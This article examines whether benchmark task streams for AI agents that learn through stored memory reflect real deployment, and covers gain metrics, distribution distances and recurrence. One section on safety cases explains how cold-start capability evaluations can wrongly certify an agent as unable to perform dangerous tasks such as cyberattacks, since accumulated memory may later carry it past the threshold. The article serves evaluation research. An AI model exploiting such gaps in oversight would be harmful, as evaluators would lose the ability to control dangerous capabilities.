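# Ecological validity of task streams used to test agents that learn during deployment

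## What a task stream is and what its results are used to claim

An AI agent is a language model inside a harness, which consists of the prompts, tools, memory and supporting code that let the model edit files, run programs or query a database. Many agents keep nothing from one task to the next. Others store notes, records of earlier attempts or working code, and read them back in later tasks. An agent's memory is everything it stores outside the model's weights and can use in later tasks. Its skill library is the part of that memory that holds reusable procedures, as text or code. The weights of such an agent stay fixed, so it learns during deployment only by writing to its memory.

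Suppose a coding agent works in one company's repository for six weeks. On the first day, it loses twenty minutes finding out that the test suite hangs unless a local database is running, and makes a note of this. In the second week, it fixes a bug in the billing code and keeps the script it used to reproduce the bug. By the fifth week, a developer has moved billing into a separate service, and the script points to files that no longer exist. The note has saved time on nearly every task since the agent wrote it. The script saved time twice before its outdated paths led the agent to look in the wrong place.

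The agent's six weeks of work form a task stream, which is a sequence of tasks given to one agent that may keep information from earlier tasks. Researchers build artificial task streams to measure how much an agent gains from its memory. Other people then use the results to support claims about deployed agents. For example, a vendor may claim that its agent improves with experience, and a developer may claim that no amount of experience will make its agent dangerous.

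### Recalling conversations and doing tasks in sequence

Much of the testing of agent memory uses questions about long conversations rather than tasks. *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (Maharana, Lee and colleagues, 2024) introduced LoCoMo, a set of dialogues between pairs of simulated speakers, each with an invented personality and a timeline of life events. Human annotators checked and edited the dialogues. The questions cover single facts, combinations of facts and the order of events. *RL-Guided Temporal Localization for Dual-Channel Retrieval in Long-Horizon Agent Memory* (2026) reports that the dialogues average 600 turns and 16,000 tokens (word fragments) over up to 32 sessions, but Hu, Wang and McAuley (2026), in *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions*, put their length at about 9,000 tokens and consider that too short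 to challenge current models.

Later benchmarks are longer and make the evidence harder to find. *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) has 500 questions about chats between a user and an assistant. The chat history for each question is about 115,000 tokens in the standard version and 1.5 million in the long one. The user rarely states a fact directly. For example, someone asking for help with car insurance might mention in passing that they have just bought a car. The system receives the question only after the last session. *LifeBench* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a year of a person's life as it would appear on a phone, in messages, calendar entries, notes and health records, with about 14 events a day. Some of its 2,003 questions concern habits that no single record mentions, such as the person's usual gym routine, so a system has to infer them from many records.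 The best memory system tested in the paper answered 55.2 percent of the questions correctly.

LoCoMo and LongMemEval are hard tests of finding and combining information, but they don't test whether an agent gets better at its work. Hu and colleagues distinguish accurate retrieval from test-time learning, which is the acquisition of new behaviour or skills during deployment without further training. In their comparison, both benchmarks cover retrieval and neither covers test-time learning. The coding agent needs to retrieve its notes, but it also needs to use them well. Wu and colleagues observed that even with perfect retrieval, changing how the model read the retrieved items changed accuracy by as much as ten points. A good score on LoCoMo would suggest that the agent can say which flag the team used in March, but only a stream of tasks can show whether it fixes the next bug sooner.

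### LifelongAgentBench and what replay did

*LifelongAgentBench* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) has one such stream for each of three environments. The database stream has 500 tasks that require SQL, the standard language for querying and changing database tables. The operating-system stream also has 500 tasks, each requiring 9 to 12 Bash commands in a Linux container. The knowledge-graph stream has 396 tasks, in which the agent must find an answer in a network of facts in 2 to 9 steps, such as following a relation or intersecting two sets of results. Software scores each result 1 or 0, for instance by comparing a hash of the final database with the correct one.

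The tasks draw on a shared list of skills, with 22 for SQL, 29 for Bash and a handful of graph operations. Each task is labelled with the skills it needs. Zheng and colleagues measure the overlap between any two tasks by taking the share of each task's skills that also occur in the other, then calculating the harmonic mean of the two shares. If one task needs four skills and another needs just two of those four, the shares are 0.5 and 1, and the overlap is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or about 0.67.

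The overlap results from how Zheng and colleagues chose the tasks. They sampled rare skills more often than common ones and made sure that every SQL skill occurs at least 20 times. They also left out the shorter operating-system tasks after memory helped little on them in preliminary tests. This is a sensible way to study memory, but it fills the stream with the kind of work where memory helps, whereas a repository's stream contains whatever work arises.

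The memory tested was experience replay, in which the harness pastes the agent's most recent successful attempts into the prompt before each new task. The table gives the share of tasks solved for each number of attempts replayed. A dash marks runs that exceeded the hardware's memory.

| Model and environment | 0 | 1 | 4 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, database | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
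| Llama-3.1-8B, operating system | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, knowledge graph | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.33 | – | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-70B, database | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, database | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.74 | – |

Zheng and colleagues conclude in their abstract that replay has "limited effectiveness", and they blame irrelevant information and the limits on how much text a model can take in. Their figures are more mixed. Replay quadrupled the smallest Llama model's success on database tasks, helped the large one somewhat, and made Qwen2.5-32B worse at every setting. Their explanation is a good one for the environments and models where replay helped little. The harness picks recent attempts, whether or not they share a skill with the task at hand. Graph attempts are also long, and sixteen of them gave Llama-3.1-8B an average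 prompt of about 56,000 tokens. When Zheng and colleagues divided the attempts into sixteen groups, ran the model on each group and took a vote, the average fell to about 11,000 tokens with accuracy almost unchanged. On database tasks, the same method raised accuracy from 0.61 to 0.75. Length also mattered within the graph tasks, where replay raised success on two-step questions from 48 to 84 percent but left it below 20 percent on questions of seven steps or more.

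Another possible reason is that the model already has the skills the tasks require. Any model trained on a large part of the internet has seen many WHERE clauses. A model that already writes sound SQL has little to learn from its own further queries, and this may be true of Qwen2.5-32B, which scores 0.82 without any memory. The coding agent's note about the hanging test suite is different, because no training data could have supplied it.

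Small differences in the table, such as the rise from 0.43 to 0.50, are weak evidence of a real effect. The same paper reports two scores 14 points apart for what looks like the same condition, Llama-3.1-8B with sixteen ungrouped attempts: 0.75 in the table and the 0.61 just mentioned. The models are also small and by now old, so the pattern of results is more useful than the absolute scores.

In *Building Self-Evolving Agents via Experience-Driven Lifelong Learning*, Cai, Hao and colleagues (2025) pointed out that LifelongAgentBench covers only technical subjects. They built StuLife, a simulation of college in which what the agent learns about regulations, courses and the campus matters for later tasks. GPT-5, the best model they tested, scored 17.9 out of 100. This score alone doesn't show how much GPT-5 learned during the simulation, because an agent that started badly and improved a lot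 could get the same score as one that started better and learned nothing.

### Gain and normalised gain

To separate learning from prior ability, one runs the same agent on the same task twice, once with the memory it has accumulated (the stateful run) and once without it (the stateless run). Gain is the first score minus the second. For task *t*,

gain(*t*) = stateful score(*t*) − stateless score(*t*).

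*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) uses this metric. Whatever makes a task easy or hard for that agent affects both scores, so it cancels out. A curve of raw scores, by contrast, may rise only because the later tasks were easier.

Twelve points of gain mean one thing to an agent that starts at 40 and another to an agent that starts at 85. Normalised gain therefore divides the average gain by the headroom, the distance between the stateless score and the maximum:

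normalised gain = (stateful − stateless) / (maximum − stateless).

If the stateless score is 40, the stateful score is 52 and the maximum is 100, the gain is 12 and the headroom is 60. The normalised gain is therefore 12 / 60 = 0.20, which means the agent's memory closed a fifth of the gap between the stateless score and the maximum.

Applied to the table above, the formula gives 0.73 for Llama-3.1-8B on database tasks at its best setting and 0.47 for Llama-3.1-70B, although the raw gains are 59 points and 9 points. For Qwen2.5-32B with four replayed attempts, it gives −0.61 for a loss of 11 points. Dividing by a small headroom magnifies both gains and losses, so the raw gain is best reported alongside the normalised one. The headroom is also overstated if some points are unobtainable. If faulty checks made 30 of the 100 points in the worked example unobtainable, the true headroom would be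 30 and the normalised gain 0.40.

Gain also depends on how well the stateless run was set up. Llama-3.1-8B solved 19 percent of the database tasks without memory, while Qwen2.5-7B, a model of about the same size, solved 74 percent. One replayed attempt doubled Llama's score, and four brought it almost level with Qwen's. The replayed attempts seem to have shown Llama how to format its answer more than they taught it SQL, and Zheng and colleagues list format violations among the failures. If so, a better instruction in the prompt would have produced most of the gain without memory. In either case, subtracting the stateless score correctly measures the difference that memory made with that particular harness.

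### From the test to the conditions of use

Ecological validity is the degree to which a result obtained under test conditions holds under the conditions of actual use. The term comes from psychology, where its meaning has been disputed. Egon Brunswik coined it in the 1940s for the correlation between a cue that reaches the senses and the object in the world that the cue indicates. He used another term, representative design, for the idea discussed here. It required an experimenter to sample the situations of an experiment from the conditions to which the result should apply, much as a pollster samples a population. Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020), in *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems*, trace how the two ideas became conflated. Kihlstrom (2021), in *Ecological Validity and “Ecological Validity”*, credits the newer sense to the psychologist Martin Orne and accepts both. OECS,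 the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, also defines the term in the newer sense.

Holleman and colleagues object that people call an experiment ecologically invalid without saying which conditions it fails to match, and that "the real world" has no properties to compare an experiment with. They recommend naming the conditions of interest. This is good advice for task streams, because a stream's ecological validity is only defined relative to a particular deployment. LifelongAgentBench, for example, might predict fairly well how an assistant will perform when it answers one analyst's database queries all day, but predict badly how the coding agent will perform in its repository.

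### Inability arguments and the cold start

How much a mismatch matters depends on what the result is used to claim. When a vendor oversells an agent that learns, its customers waste money. The stakes are higher when the result supports a safety case, which *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) defines as a structured rationale that a system is unlikely to cause significant harm in a particular setting. The simplest argument a safety case can contain is an inability argument, which holds that the system is safe because it cannot do the specified harmful thing. According to the AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, this argument is implicit whenever anyone uses capability evaluations to show that a system is safe.

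The argument begins with a red team, people who play the attacker and work out how someone could cause the harm with the system's help, or how the system could cause it alone. The red team then designs proxy tasks that are easier to run than the real plans, chosen so that a system that fails them could not carry out those plans. For cyberattacks, these might be capture-the-flag exercises, in which the system must break into a practice machine. The evaluators show that the system fails the proxy tasks even after being fine-tuned to pass them. Finally, they have to argue that such systems will keep failing, in the words of Clymer and colleagues, "even as they learn or are modified during the deployment window".

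That last premise is plausible for a system that forgets everything between tasks, but for an agent with memory it needs evidence that the usual kind of test does not provide. In that test, the evaluator gives the agent an empty memory for each proxy task (a cold start) and so measures its stateless score. A deployed agent, however, starts its thousandth task with notes from the previous 999, so testing it requires a warm start, with memory built up beforehand. Suppose the worked example above concerned a dangerous capability and the evaluators had set the threshold at 50. The agent would score 40 from a cold start and be judged incapable, even though it scores 52 with its accumulated memory.

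Fine-tuning narrows the gap left by a cold start but does not close it. A defender of the cold start can argue that if a model fails after training on expert demonstrations, there is little reason to expect it to do better with its own notes, since good demonstrations probably teach more general skill. But Clymer and colleagues limit this inference to strategies represented in the fine-tuning data, and an agent's memory can hold things no demonstrator knew, such as the layout of one company's network or why yesterday's attempt on it failed. They also list new knowledge from online learning among the reasons to keep monitoring a system after its release.

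Some inability arguments still hold once an agent has memory. If the cold-start score is 5 and the threshold is 50, a gain of 12 leaves the agent well below it. The argument weakens when the margin is about as large as the gain the agent could reach in use. The AI Security Institute makes a similar point about capability evaluations in general, that confidence in an inability argument should fall as scores approach the threshold. Evaluators therefore need an estimate of the gain, which they will usually take from a benchmark. If the benchmark overstates the gain, they will be too cautious, and if it understates the gain, they may approve an agent that crosses the threshold some weeks later. For a vendor's claim of improvement, the dangerous error is overstating the gain. Calling a benchmark unrealistic is thus of little use without specifying whether it overstates or understates the gain.

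A warm start does not remove the difficulty either, because somebody has to fill the memory first. The obvious way to do that is to run the agent through a task stream, which may not resemble the one it will face later.

### Five differences to check

A test stream can differ from a deployment in five respects: recurrence, diversity, change over time, the number of users and access to tools.

Recurrence is the share of tasks in a stream for which an earlier task offers something reusable. Memory can't help without it, and a benchmark with more recurrence than the deployment will, other things equal, overstate the gain from memory. The figure is hard to interpret without a definition of what counts as reusable. In LifelongAgentBench, for example, two tasks overlap if both need a subquery, but two tasks in the repository might share no named skill and still both depend on the note about the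 test suite.

Diversity concerns how many kinds of work go into one memory. Zheng and colleagues report each of their environments separately, so an agent writing SQL sees earlier SQL work. The coding agent, however, might write a query, then change a deployment script, then draft release notes, using the same memory throughout. Notes from one kind of work can then worsen performance on another, which is called interference. A benchmark that separates the kinds of work has little chance of detecting it.

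The repository also changes over time, as the billing script showed. Such a change, whether in the tasks that arrive or in the environment where the agent does them, is a distribution shift. LifelongAgentBench has none by design, because the harness deletes each database table and destroys each container when the task ends. This prevents changes left by one task from affecting the scores on later ones, but the agent never has to deal with the effects of its own earlier work or anybody else's.

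The discussion so far assumes one agent and one stream of tasks. A company with forty developers may have all their agents share one memory. Each agent then gets useful notes much sooner than it could have written them itself, but it also gets other agents' mistakes.

Access to tools covers both the tools an agent can use and the feedback it receives. LifelongAgentBench replays only successful attempts, which it can identify because a checker marks every task as solved or failed. In the repository, some tasks end with a passing test suite, others with a developer merging the change without comment, and many with no verdict. An agent that has to guess which of its attempts worked will store some failures as examples to follow. But it may also have a debugger, a search engine and the full history of the code, none of which the benchmark provided. Differences in tool access alone could therefore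 make the benchmark overstate or understate how well the agent would perform in the repository.

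## Measuring what users ask a deployed agent to do

Comparing a test stream with a deployment requires knowing what people ask the deployed agent to do. The company with the coding agent can learn this from its logs, since the harness records every message a developer sends. An analyst first decides what counts as one task, such as a single message or a session (a whole conversation between a user and the agent). The analyst then sorts the tasks into categories, such as fixing a bug or explaining code, and calculates each category's share of the total. These shares form a task distribution. Sorting a benchmark's tasks into the same categories gives a second distribution to compare with the first.

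The choice of what to count can change the result greatly. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compared use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with use of ChatGPT. Among engineers with business accounts, Codex produced 26.8 percent of the average user's output but 88.3 percent of the group's total output, because the people who use Codex get much more text from it. For an agent with memory, the right way to count depends on who shares the memory. If each developer's agent keeps its own notes, the average over developers describes a typical stream, but if forty developers share one memory, that memory receives the pooled total, and a few heavy users may supply most of it.

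### Two distances between distributions

The simpler measure of distance is total variation (TV). For each category, one takes the difference between the two shares, ignoring its sign, then adds up the differences and halves the sum:

TV(*p*, *q*) = ½ Σ |*p*(*c*) − *q*(*c*)|,

where *p*(*c*) and *q*(*c*) are the shares of category *c* in the deployment and in the benchmark. The result is the fraction of the benchmark's tasks that would have to change category for the two distributions to match.

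Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) compares each distribution with *m*, the average of the two:

JSD(*p*, *q*) = ½ Σ *p*(*c*) log₂(*p*(*c*)/*m*(*c*)) + ½ Σ *q*(*c*) log₂(*q*(*c*)/*m*(*c*)).

With logarithms to base 2, JSD is measured in bits and lies between 0 and 1. If someone tosses a fair coin, draws a task from the deployment on heads or from the benchmark on tails, and reveals only the task's category, JSD is the average amount of information the category gives about the toss. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no category in common, because the category then shows how the coin landed.

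Take a deployment in which half the tasks are bug fixes and half are questions about code, and a benchmark with 90 percent bug fixes and 10 percent questions. Both shares differ by 0.4, so TV is ½ × (0.4 + 0.4) = 0.4. The average distribution is 70 percent bug fixes and 30 percent questions, which gives

JSD = ½ × [0.5 log₂(0.5/0.7) + 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.3)] + ½ × [0.9 log₂(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.3)] ≈ ½ × 0.126 + ½ × 0.168 ≈ 0.147 bits.

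TV also limits how far a mismatch in categories can distort an average. Suppose memory adds 20 points on bug fixes and nothing on questions. The average gain is then 10 points in the deployment and 18 in the benchmark, so the benchmark overstates the gain by 8 points, which is TV times the 20-point spread between the categories. This is the largest error a mismatch of that size can cause if the gain within each category is the same in both streams. That assumption is reasonable for stateless scores but doubtful for gain, because an agent in a stream with more bug fixes has more earlier ones to learn from.

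### How 76,155 sessions became 281 tasks

The most thorough comparison of this kind concerns OpenClaw, an open-source program for running agents that edit files, inspect code and execute commands. In *REALCLAWBENCH*, Lv, Li and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from some of the logged sessions in which one organisation's employees used OpenClaw for their ordinary work.

| Stage | Number left | What the step did |
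|---|---|---|
| Raw calls to the model | 450,766 | |
| Sessions | 110,170 | grouped calls into conversations |
| Sessions with tools | 76,155 | kept those in which the agent had at least one tool |
| Cleaned | 40,713 | removed templates, scheduled jobs, memory maintenance and other automatic messages |
| High quality | 6,995 | removed unclear requests, duplicates and anything containing secrets |
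| Scorable | 5,260 | removed sessions without a final state that a program could check |
| Drafted tasks | 414 | built a workspace and a checker for each |
| Released tasks | 281 | removed unstable or ambiguous tasks by hand |

One released task thus represents about 271 sessions with tools. To keep the filters from changing the mix of categories, Lv and colleagues sampled common categories in proportion to their share of the cleaned sessions and guaranteed rare categories a minimum. For each sampled session, they rebuilt the files the agent had started with, rewrote the user's request so it made sense on its own, and wrote a program to check the outcome. One task asks for a script that animates the chain rule from calculus. Its checker tests whether the file is in the right folder, compiles, and defines at least six of the seven requested scenes, but not whether the animation explains the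 chain rule.

Querying data or code makes up 31.3 percent of the released tasks, fixing code 22.4 percent, creating files 20.3 percent, building projects 17.4 percent and executing commands 8.5 percent. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of fourteen models, solved 65.8 percent. Every task starts in a clean workspace, so these scores are stateless and do not measure gain. The benchmark is useful here because its differences from real use have been measured.

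| Benchmark | Its tasks | JSD, main window | TV, main window | JSD, later window | TV, later window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealClawBench | rebuilt OpenClaw sessions | 0.146 | 0.271 | 0.120 | 0.263 |
| WildClawBench | long tasks for OpenClaw | 0.283 | 0.370 | 0.336 | 0.427 |
| Claw-Eval | tasks for autonomous agents | 0.335 | 0.538 | 0.402 | 0.621 |
| WorkArena | office work on websites | 0.607 | 0.798 | 0.710 | 0.871 |
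| SWE-bench | issues from GitHub projects | 0.615 | 0.804 | 0.640 | 0.823 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | hard command-line tasks | 0.905 | 0.971 | 0.922 | 0.978 |
| WebArena | long tasks on websites | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| OSWorld | tasks on a desktop computer | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The main window contains the 76,155 sessions that supplied the tasks, so the benchmark should be expected to resemble it. Lv and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with 11,638 later sessions, none of which had supplied a released task. RealClawBench was still the closest, and slightly closer than before. This is good evidence that the match lasts for some time, but it provides no evidence about other users, because both windows come from the same organisation.

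The distances for SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench probably reflect little more than which category each benchmark falls into and how common that category is in the deployment. If all of a benchmark's tasks fall into one category, its TV is one minus that category's share of the deployment. A share of 19.6 percent gives a TV of 0.804 and a JSD of 0.615, which are exactly the table's values for SWE-bench. The figures for Terminal-Bench fit a single category with 2.9 percent of the sessions. SWE-bench may still be an accurate test of the fifth of OpenClaw's work that it covers.

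A distance of 1.000 means that no category contains both a benchmark task and an OpenClaw session. Lv and colleagues point out that they designed the categories for OpenClaw and that the value does not make WebArena or OSWorld unrealistic. If a company's staff used an agent to fill in web forms, WebArena might be close to their usage and RealClawBench might be at a distance of 1.000. The value also can't be used to judge how different the tasks are, because both measures reach their maximum whenever two distributions have no categories in common.

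The paper's abstract gives the largest divergence between the released tasks and the source as 0.0448, less than a third of the 0.146 in the table. The 0.0448 comes from a check on the effect of the filters, in which Lv and colleagues compared the 281 tasks with the 76,155 sessions by type of task (0.0294), number of user turns (0.0232), number of tools available (0.0448) and number of tool calls (0.0233). The 0.146, like the 0.0294, compares types of task, but it uses a separate set of categories that also has to fit the tasks of all the other benchmarks.

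Even the two figures for task categories, 0.0294 and 0.146, differ by a factor of five, although they compare the same tasks with the same sessions and differ only in how these are sorted into categories. Merging categories can never increase either distance, and if there were only one category, every benchmark would score a perfect 0. Distances can therefore be compared within one table, where the categories stay fixed, but not between papers.

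### The order of requests within a session

RealClawBench condenses each session into a single instruction, but real users often send several messages and change the subject between them. *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (Slinko, Golubev and Titov, 2026) analyzes 4,782 sessions from users of JetBrains programming editors. Of these sessions, 50.9 percent have one user message. The study focuses on the 33 percent that have at least three.

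A language model assigned each message in the JetBrains data to one of sixteen types, such as bug fix, planning or code review. New features and bug fixes account for 44.8 percent of the messages, compared with 93.8 percent of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench. Many of the other messages are requests that rarely appear in SWE-Bench Pro, including general programming questions (9.7 percent) and requests to explain the project's own code (6.1 percent).

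Slinko and colleagues describe a set of sessions by its Task Flow, which consists of three distributions: *P*<sub>L</sub> for the lengths of sessions, *P*<sub>T</sub> for the types of messages, and *P*<sub>R</sub> for the transitions from one type to the next. The transitions record, for instance, how often a planning request follows a question. To compare a benchmark with a target, they compute a similarity *S* = 1 − JSD for each of the three distributions and combine the results in an alignment score:

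alignment = 100 × (*S*<sub>L</sub> × *S*<sub>T</sub> × *S*<sub>R</sub>)<sup>1/3</sup>.

The score multiplies the similarities, so a complete mismatch in any one of them makes it zero. SWE-Bench Pro in its original form scores zero because each of its tasks has one message, while the target includes only sessions with three or more. If the target had included the shorter sessions, SWE-Bench Pro would have matched the length of half of them. Slinko and colleagues accept that such a filter is part of the target's definition, so the zero is correct for long sessions but doesn't measure how well the benchmark matches JetBrains users in general.

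SWE-TaskFlow is a version of SWE-Bench Pro modified to bring it closer to the target. A language model split each issue into three messages that reveal the requirements step by step, while the code and the final tests stayed the same. This worked for 700 of the 731 public tasks and raised the alignment score from 0 to 59.6. Adding 454 questions about the code, in positions chosen by an optimiser, raised it to 77.8. That version has component similarities of 0.840 for length, 0.815 for type and 0.688 for transitions.

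In a pilot on the 700 tasks, four models received each issue either whole or in three parts. Splitting roughly doubled the cost per task, but success rates rose for some models and fell for others, mostly by no more than they varied between repeated runs. The pilot had only three runs per condition and no significance tests, so it can't rule out a small effect on success. The result suggests that the form of the requests matters more when an agent's memory saves time or money than when it helps the agent solve more tasks. If the coding agent received each task in three messages, it might run the test suite three times, and its note about the hanging suite would save more time, but a benchmark that counts only solved tasks would not measure the difference.

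### Whether one product can stand in for another

The best evidence on this question also comes from Slinko and colleagues, who applied the same classifier to long sessions from three public collections. SpecStory, which contains chats with assistants built into programming editors, was closest to the JetBrains data but had more planning. Short operational requests dominated DataClaw, a collection contributed by users of coding agents. Execution and planning were most common in SWE-chat. Alignment scores differed greatly between targets. Versions of the benchmark with split issues and added questions scored between 75.6 and 77.8 against the JetBrains target, while similar versions of a 64-task subset scored between 43.9 and 45.6 against SWE-chat.

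Published shares from other products are harder to compare because each study has its own categories and units. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) found that debugging accounts for 12.1 percent of prompts and understanding existing code for 18.2 percent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that fixing code accounts for 26 percent of about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and planning and exploring together for 14 percent. Some of this difference may be due to the users, and some to the units. A session that Anthropic counts once, as a bug fix, may contain ten prompts, including three in which the user asks how the code works.

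Different groups also use the same product differently. Johnston and colleagues found that outside organisations used Codex mainly for writing and understanding code, while OpenAI's own staff did more research, operations and business work with it. They warn that OpenAI is an unusual user, so a company that copied the distribution of its staff's tasks would be copying an unusual pattern of use.

The mix of tasks also changes over time. Anthropic reports that between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing code fell from 33 to 19 percent. The share spent operating software rose from 14 to 21 percent, and the combined share for writing and data analysis rose from about 10 to 20 percent. These increases alone imply a TV of at least 0.17 between the two months. A benchmark that matched Claude Code's use exactly in October and kept the same tasks would therefore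 have differed from April's use by at least that much.

Coding is also only part of what agents do. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the tool calls that agents make through Anthropic's public API, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which cites Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Its share of tasks may well be smaller, because a task that needs many calls adds more to this count than one that needs few.

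When session logs are private, the tools people build for agents provide indirect evidence of what users ask agents to do. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) sorts 177,000 of these tools by type of task and compares the result with how people use Anthropic's chatbot. The tools show which tasks somebody thought worth automating, but not how often anyone uses them.

Queries can also be compared by meaning instead of by fixed categories. *Agentic Search in the Wild* (Ning, Long and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the logs of a search service that answered 14.44 million requests from research agents. The researchers used a language model to measure how close each of a million queries was in meaning to the questions in four benchmarks for such agents (GAIA, FRAMES, HLE and WebWalkerQA). Only 0.37 percent came close to any of them. The researchers wanted to check that the traffic did not consist of people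 running benchmarks, and the low figure supports that. It would be a poor measure of how realistic the benchmarks are, because two requests for a composer's birthplace are the same kind of task but may be far apart in meaning if one is about Bach and the other about Bartók.

So a distribution from one product is a weak guide to another. Slinko and colleagues advise benchmark builders to name the users and period they have in mind and measure the Task Flow for those users in that period, which requires only the users' messages. If no such data exist, they suggest using the closest public collection as a provisional target and saying so. For the company in the example, a few weeks of its own logs would probably be more useful than any of the public collections.

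### What the logs leave out

Even a company's own logs can mislead if they are incomplete, and the public ones are far from a random sample of users. Baumann and colleagues could include only developers who had installed a logging tool and published its logs, and they describe this group as early adopters. SpecStory data has a similar bias. *Programming by Chat* (Tang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11,579 SpecStory sessions and found that 67.3 percent of the repositories had a single contributor and that the median repository had 15 commits on 4 active days. Such data would be a bad model for a six-week stream in a company's repository, because an agent with a new one-person project has little history to learn from and no colleagues whose changes could make its notes outdated.

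Some studies exclude whole kinds of use. Tang and colleagues removed 1,705 sessions with command-line agents because the logs mixed users' messages with tool output. Anthropic studied only sessions in which a person took part, and acknowledges that use without one is a substantial share of the activity. That share probably includes much of the most repetitive work, such as nightly log checks started by a script.

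Researchers also remove repetition on purpose. Tang and colleagues discarded 3,512 duplicate files, most of them backup copies, which was clearly right. The cleaning step in RealClawBench is less clearly justified. It removed scheduled jobs, repeated attempts at the same task and text that the software had inserted, which together came to 46.5 percent of the sessions with tools, and 70 percent in the later window. Scheduled jobs may be where memory helps most, because the agent does the same work each time. If so, a task stream made from the cleaned sessions would understate the gain that the organisation's own agent could reach.

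For privacy reasons, Lv and colleagues had to leave out or simplify many tasks that depend on private services or confidential files. As with the hanging test suite, these are the tasks where an agent's own notes would help most. To make scoring possible, they also dropped sessions that had failed without a state to check, which probably removed some of the harder tasks and some of the room for improvement.

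Turning a session into a test can change the request as well. Lv and colleagues checked instructions for eight features, such as a named file or an explicit limit, and found an average of 6.37 in RealClawBench and 3.85 in SWE-bench. They take the difference as a sign of realism, but the RealClawBench instructions are not the users' own words, and rewriting a request so that it makes sense on its own tends to add these features. JetBrains users open a session with about 31 words on average, while the instruction for the chain-rule script is several paragraphs long. Memory is more useful when the request is vague. An agent that has learned which folder a developer always means loses that advantage once the instruction names the folder.

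The classifiers also introduce errors. When Slinko and colleagues had three language models label the same 100 sessions, any two of them agreed on 76.1 percent of the messages on average. If a classifier makes the same mistakes on the logs as on the benchmark, it blurs both distributions and makes them look more alike than they are. But it may well make different mistakes on a terse message than on a polished issue, which could make the distributions look either more or less alike than they are.

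The tasks that matter most to an inability argument are rare in any usage log, because few people try to plan a cyberattack with an agent at work, and those who do are unlikely to publish the session. A stream that matches ordinary use will therefore contain almost none of these tasks. Slinko and colleagues see the same problem with destructive commands and recommend testing rare but serious requests separately. In a test with a warm start, usage logs can guide what goes into the agent's memory beforehand, but the tasks that follow still have to come from a red team.

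### Equal shares with and without repetition

Even a perfect match in task types does not guarantee the right gain. For example, two streams might each alternate fifty bug fixes with fifty database queries. In one stream, every bug fix concerns the same unreliable test and every query produces the same sales report. In the other, each bug is in a different program and each query concerns a different database. TV and JSD between the two streams are both zero, and the Task Flows are identical because the types follow each other in the same order.

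An agent with memory could solve the first stream almost entirely from its notes after the first few tasks, but might never find a use for them in the second. Real deployments lie in between. According to Johnston and colleagues, 30.4 percent of the Codex users in organisations invoked a skill in one week of June 2026. They mention recurring reports among the uses of the skills that people write themselves. People who write down a procedure for an agent presumably expect to need it again. How often they do can't be determined from the shares of task types, only by comparing the tasks in a stream with each other.

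## Measuring how often tasks recur

Measuring recurrence within a stream requires a rule for when a later task repeats an earlier one. Suppose the coding agent does ten tasks in one week. On five nights it updates the project's dependencies and runs the tests. It also translates the invoice page into German for one developer and into French for another, writes database migrations for two unrelated features, and fixes a bug on the login page. All ten tasks require the test suite, so the note about starting a local database helps with every task after the one that prompted it. How often tasks recurred that week depends on which of these similarities count.

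| Level | What a later task shares with an earlier one | What the agent can reuse | Recurrence, counting this level and those above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same job | The whole request | A finished script | 0.4 |
| Same template | The form of the request, with new values | A script with blanks to fill in | 0.5 |
| Shared skill | A procedure, within a different request | Instructions for the procedure | 0.6 |
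| Shared hidden structure | Facts about the environment that the request does not mention | A note | 0.9 |

A higher figure in the last column does not mean that memory helps more. A finished script can replace almost all the work of a nightly update, while the note saves twenty minutes on a task that may take hours. Hidden structure is also the hardest level to find in a log, because the wording of a bug report and a translation request gives no sign that the same note helps with both.

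### Three measurements in three units

The largest dataset concerns whole jobs. In *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure*, Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) analysed a sample of 1.42 million tasks from two weeks of activity on a production platform where people use agents for coding, testing, data analysis, office work and automated operations. Users started 64.2 percent of the tasks. The other 35.8 percent, which the paper calls agent-triggered, started automatically.

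The researchers grouped repeated runs of the same automated work among the agent-triggered tasks and measured the time between runs. Groups with a median gap of 30 minutes or less contained 88.3 percent of the recurring tasks. This figure describes how soon recurring tasks come back, not what share of all tasks recur, because its denominator leaves out every task that does not recur. The recurring groups contain only agent-triggered tasks, so they can make up at most 35.8 percent of all tasks, and less if some automatic activations happen only once. The grouping also ignores repeats among the requests that users typed, so the share of all tasks that repeat an earlier job could be higher or lower than 35.8 percent.

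A few very frequent jobs account for most of the repetition. The median gap between runs is 30 minutes if each group counts once, but 5.5 minutes if groups are weighted by their number of tasks. A job that runs every 5.5 minutes runs about 3,700 times in two weeks, and an agent has probably learned most of what it can from the first few runs. Agent-triggered tasks tend to be small. Half of them lasted less than 7.6 seconds, and nine in ten needed no more than five requests to the model. The corresponding figures for user-triggered tasks were 21.1 seconds and twelve requests. Memory can't save much time on an eight-second job, although small savings add up over thousands of runs.

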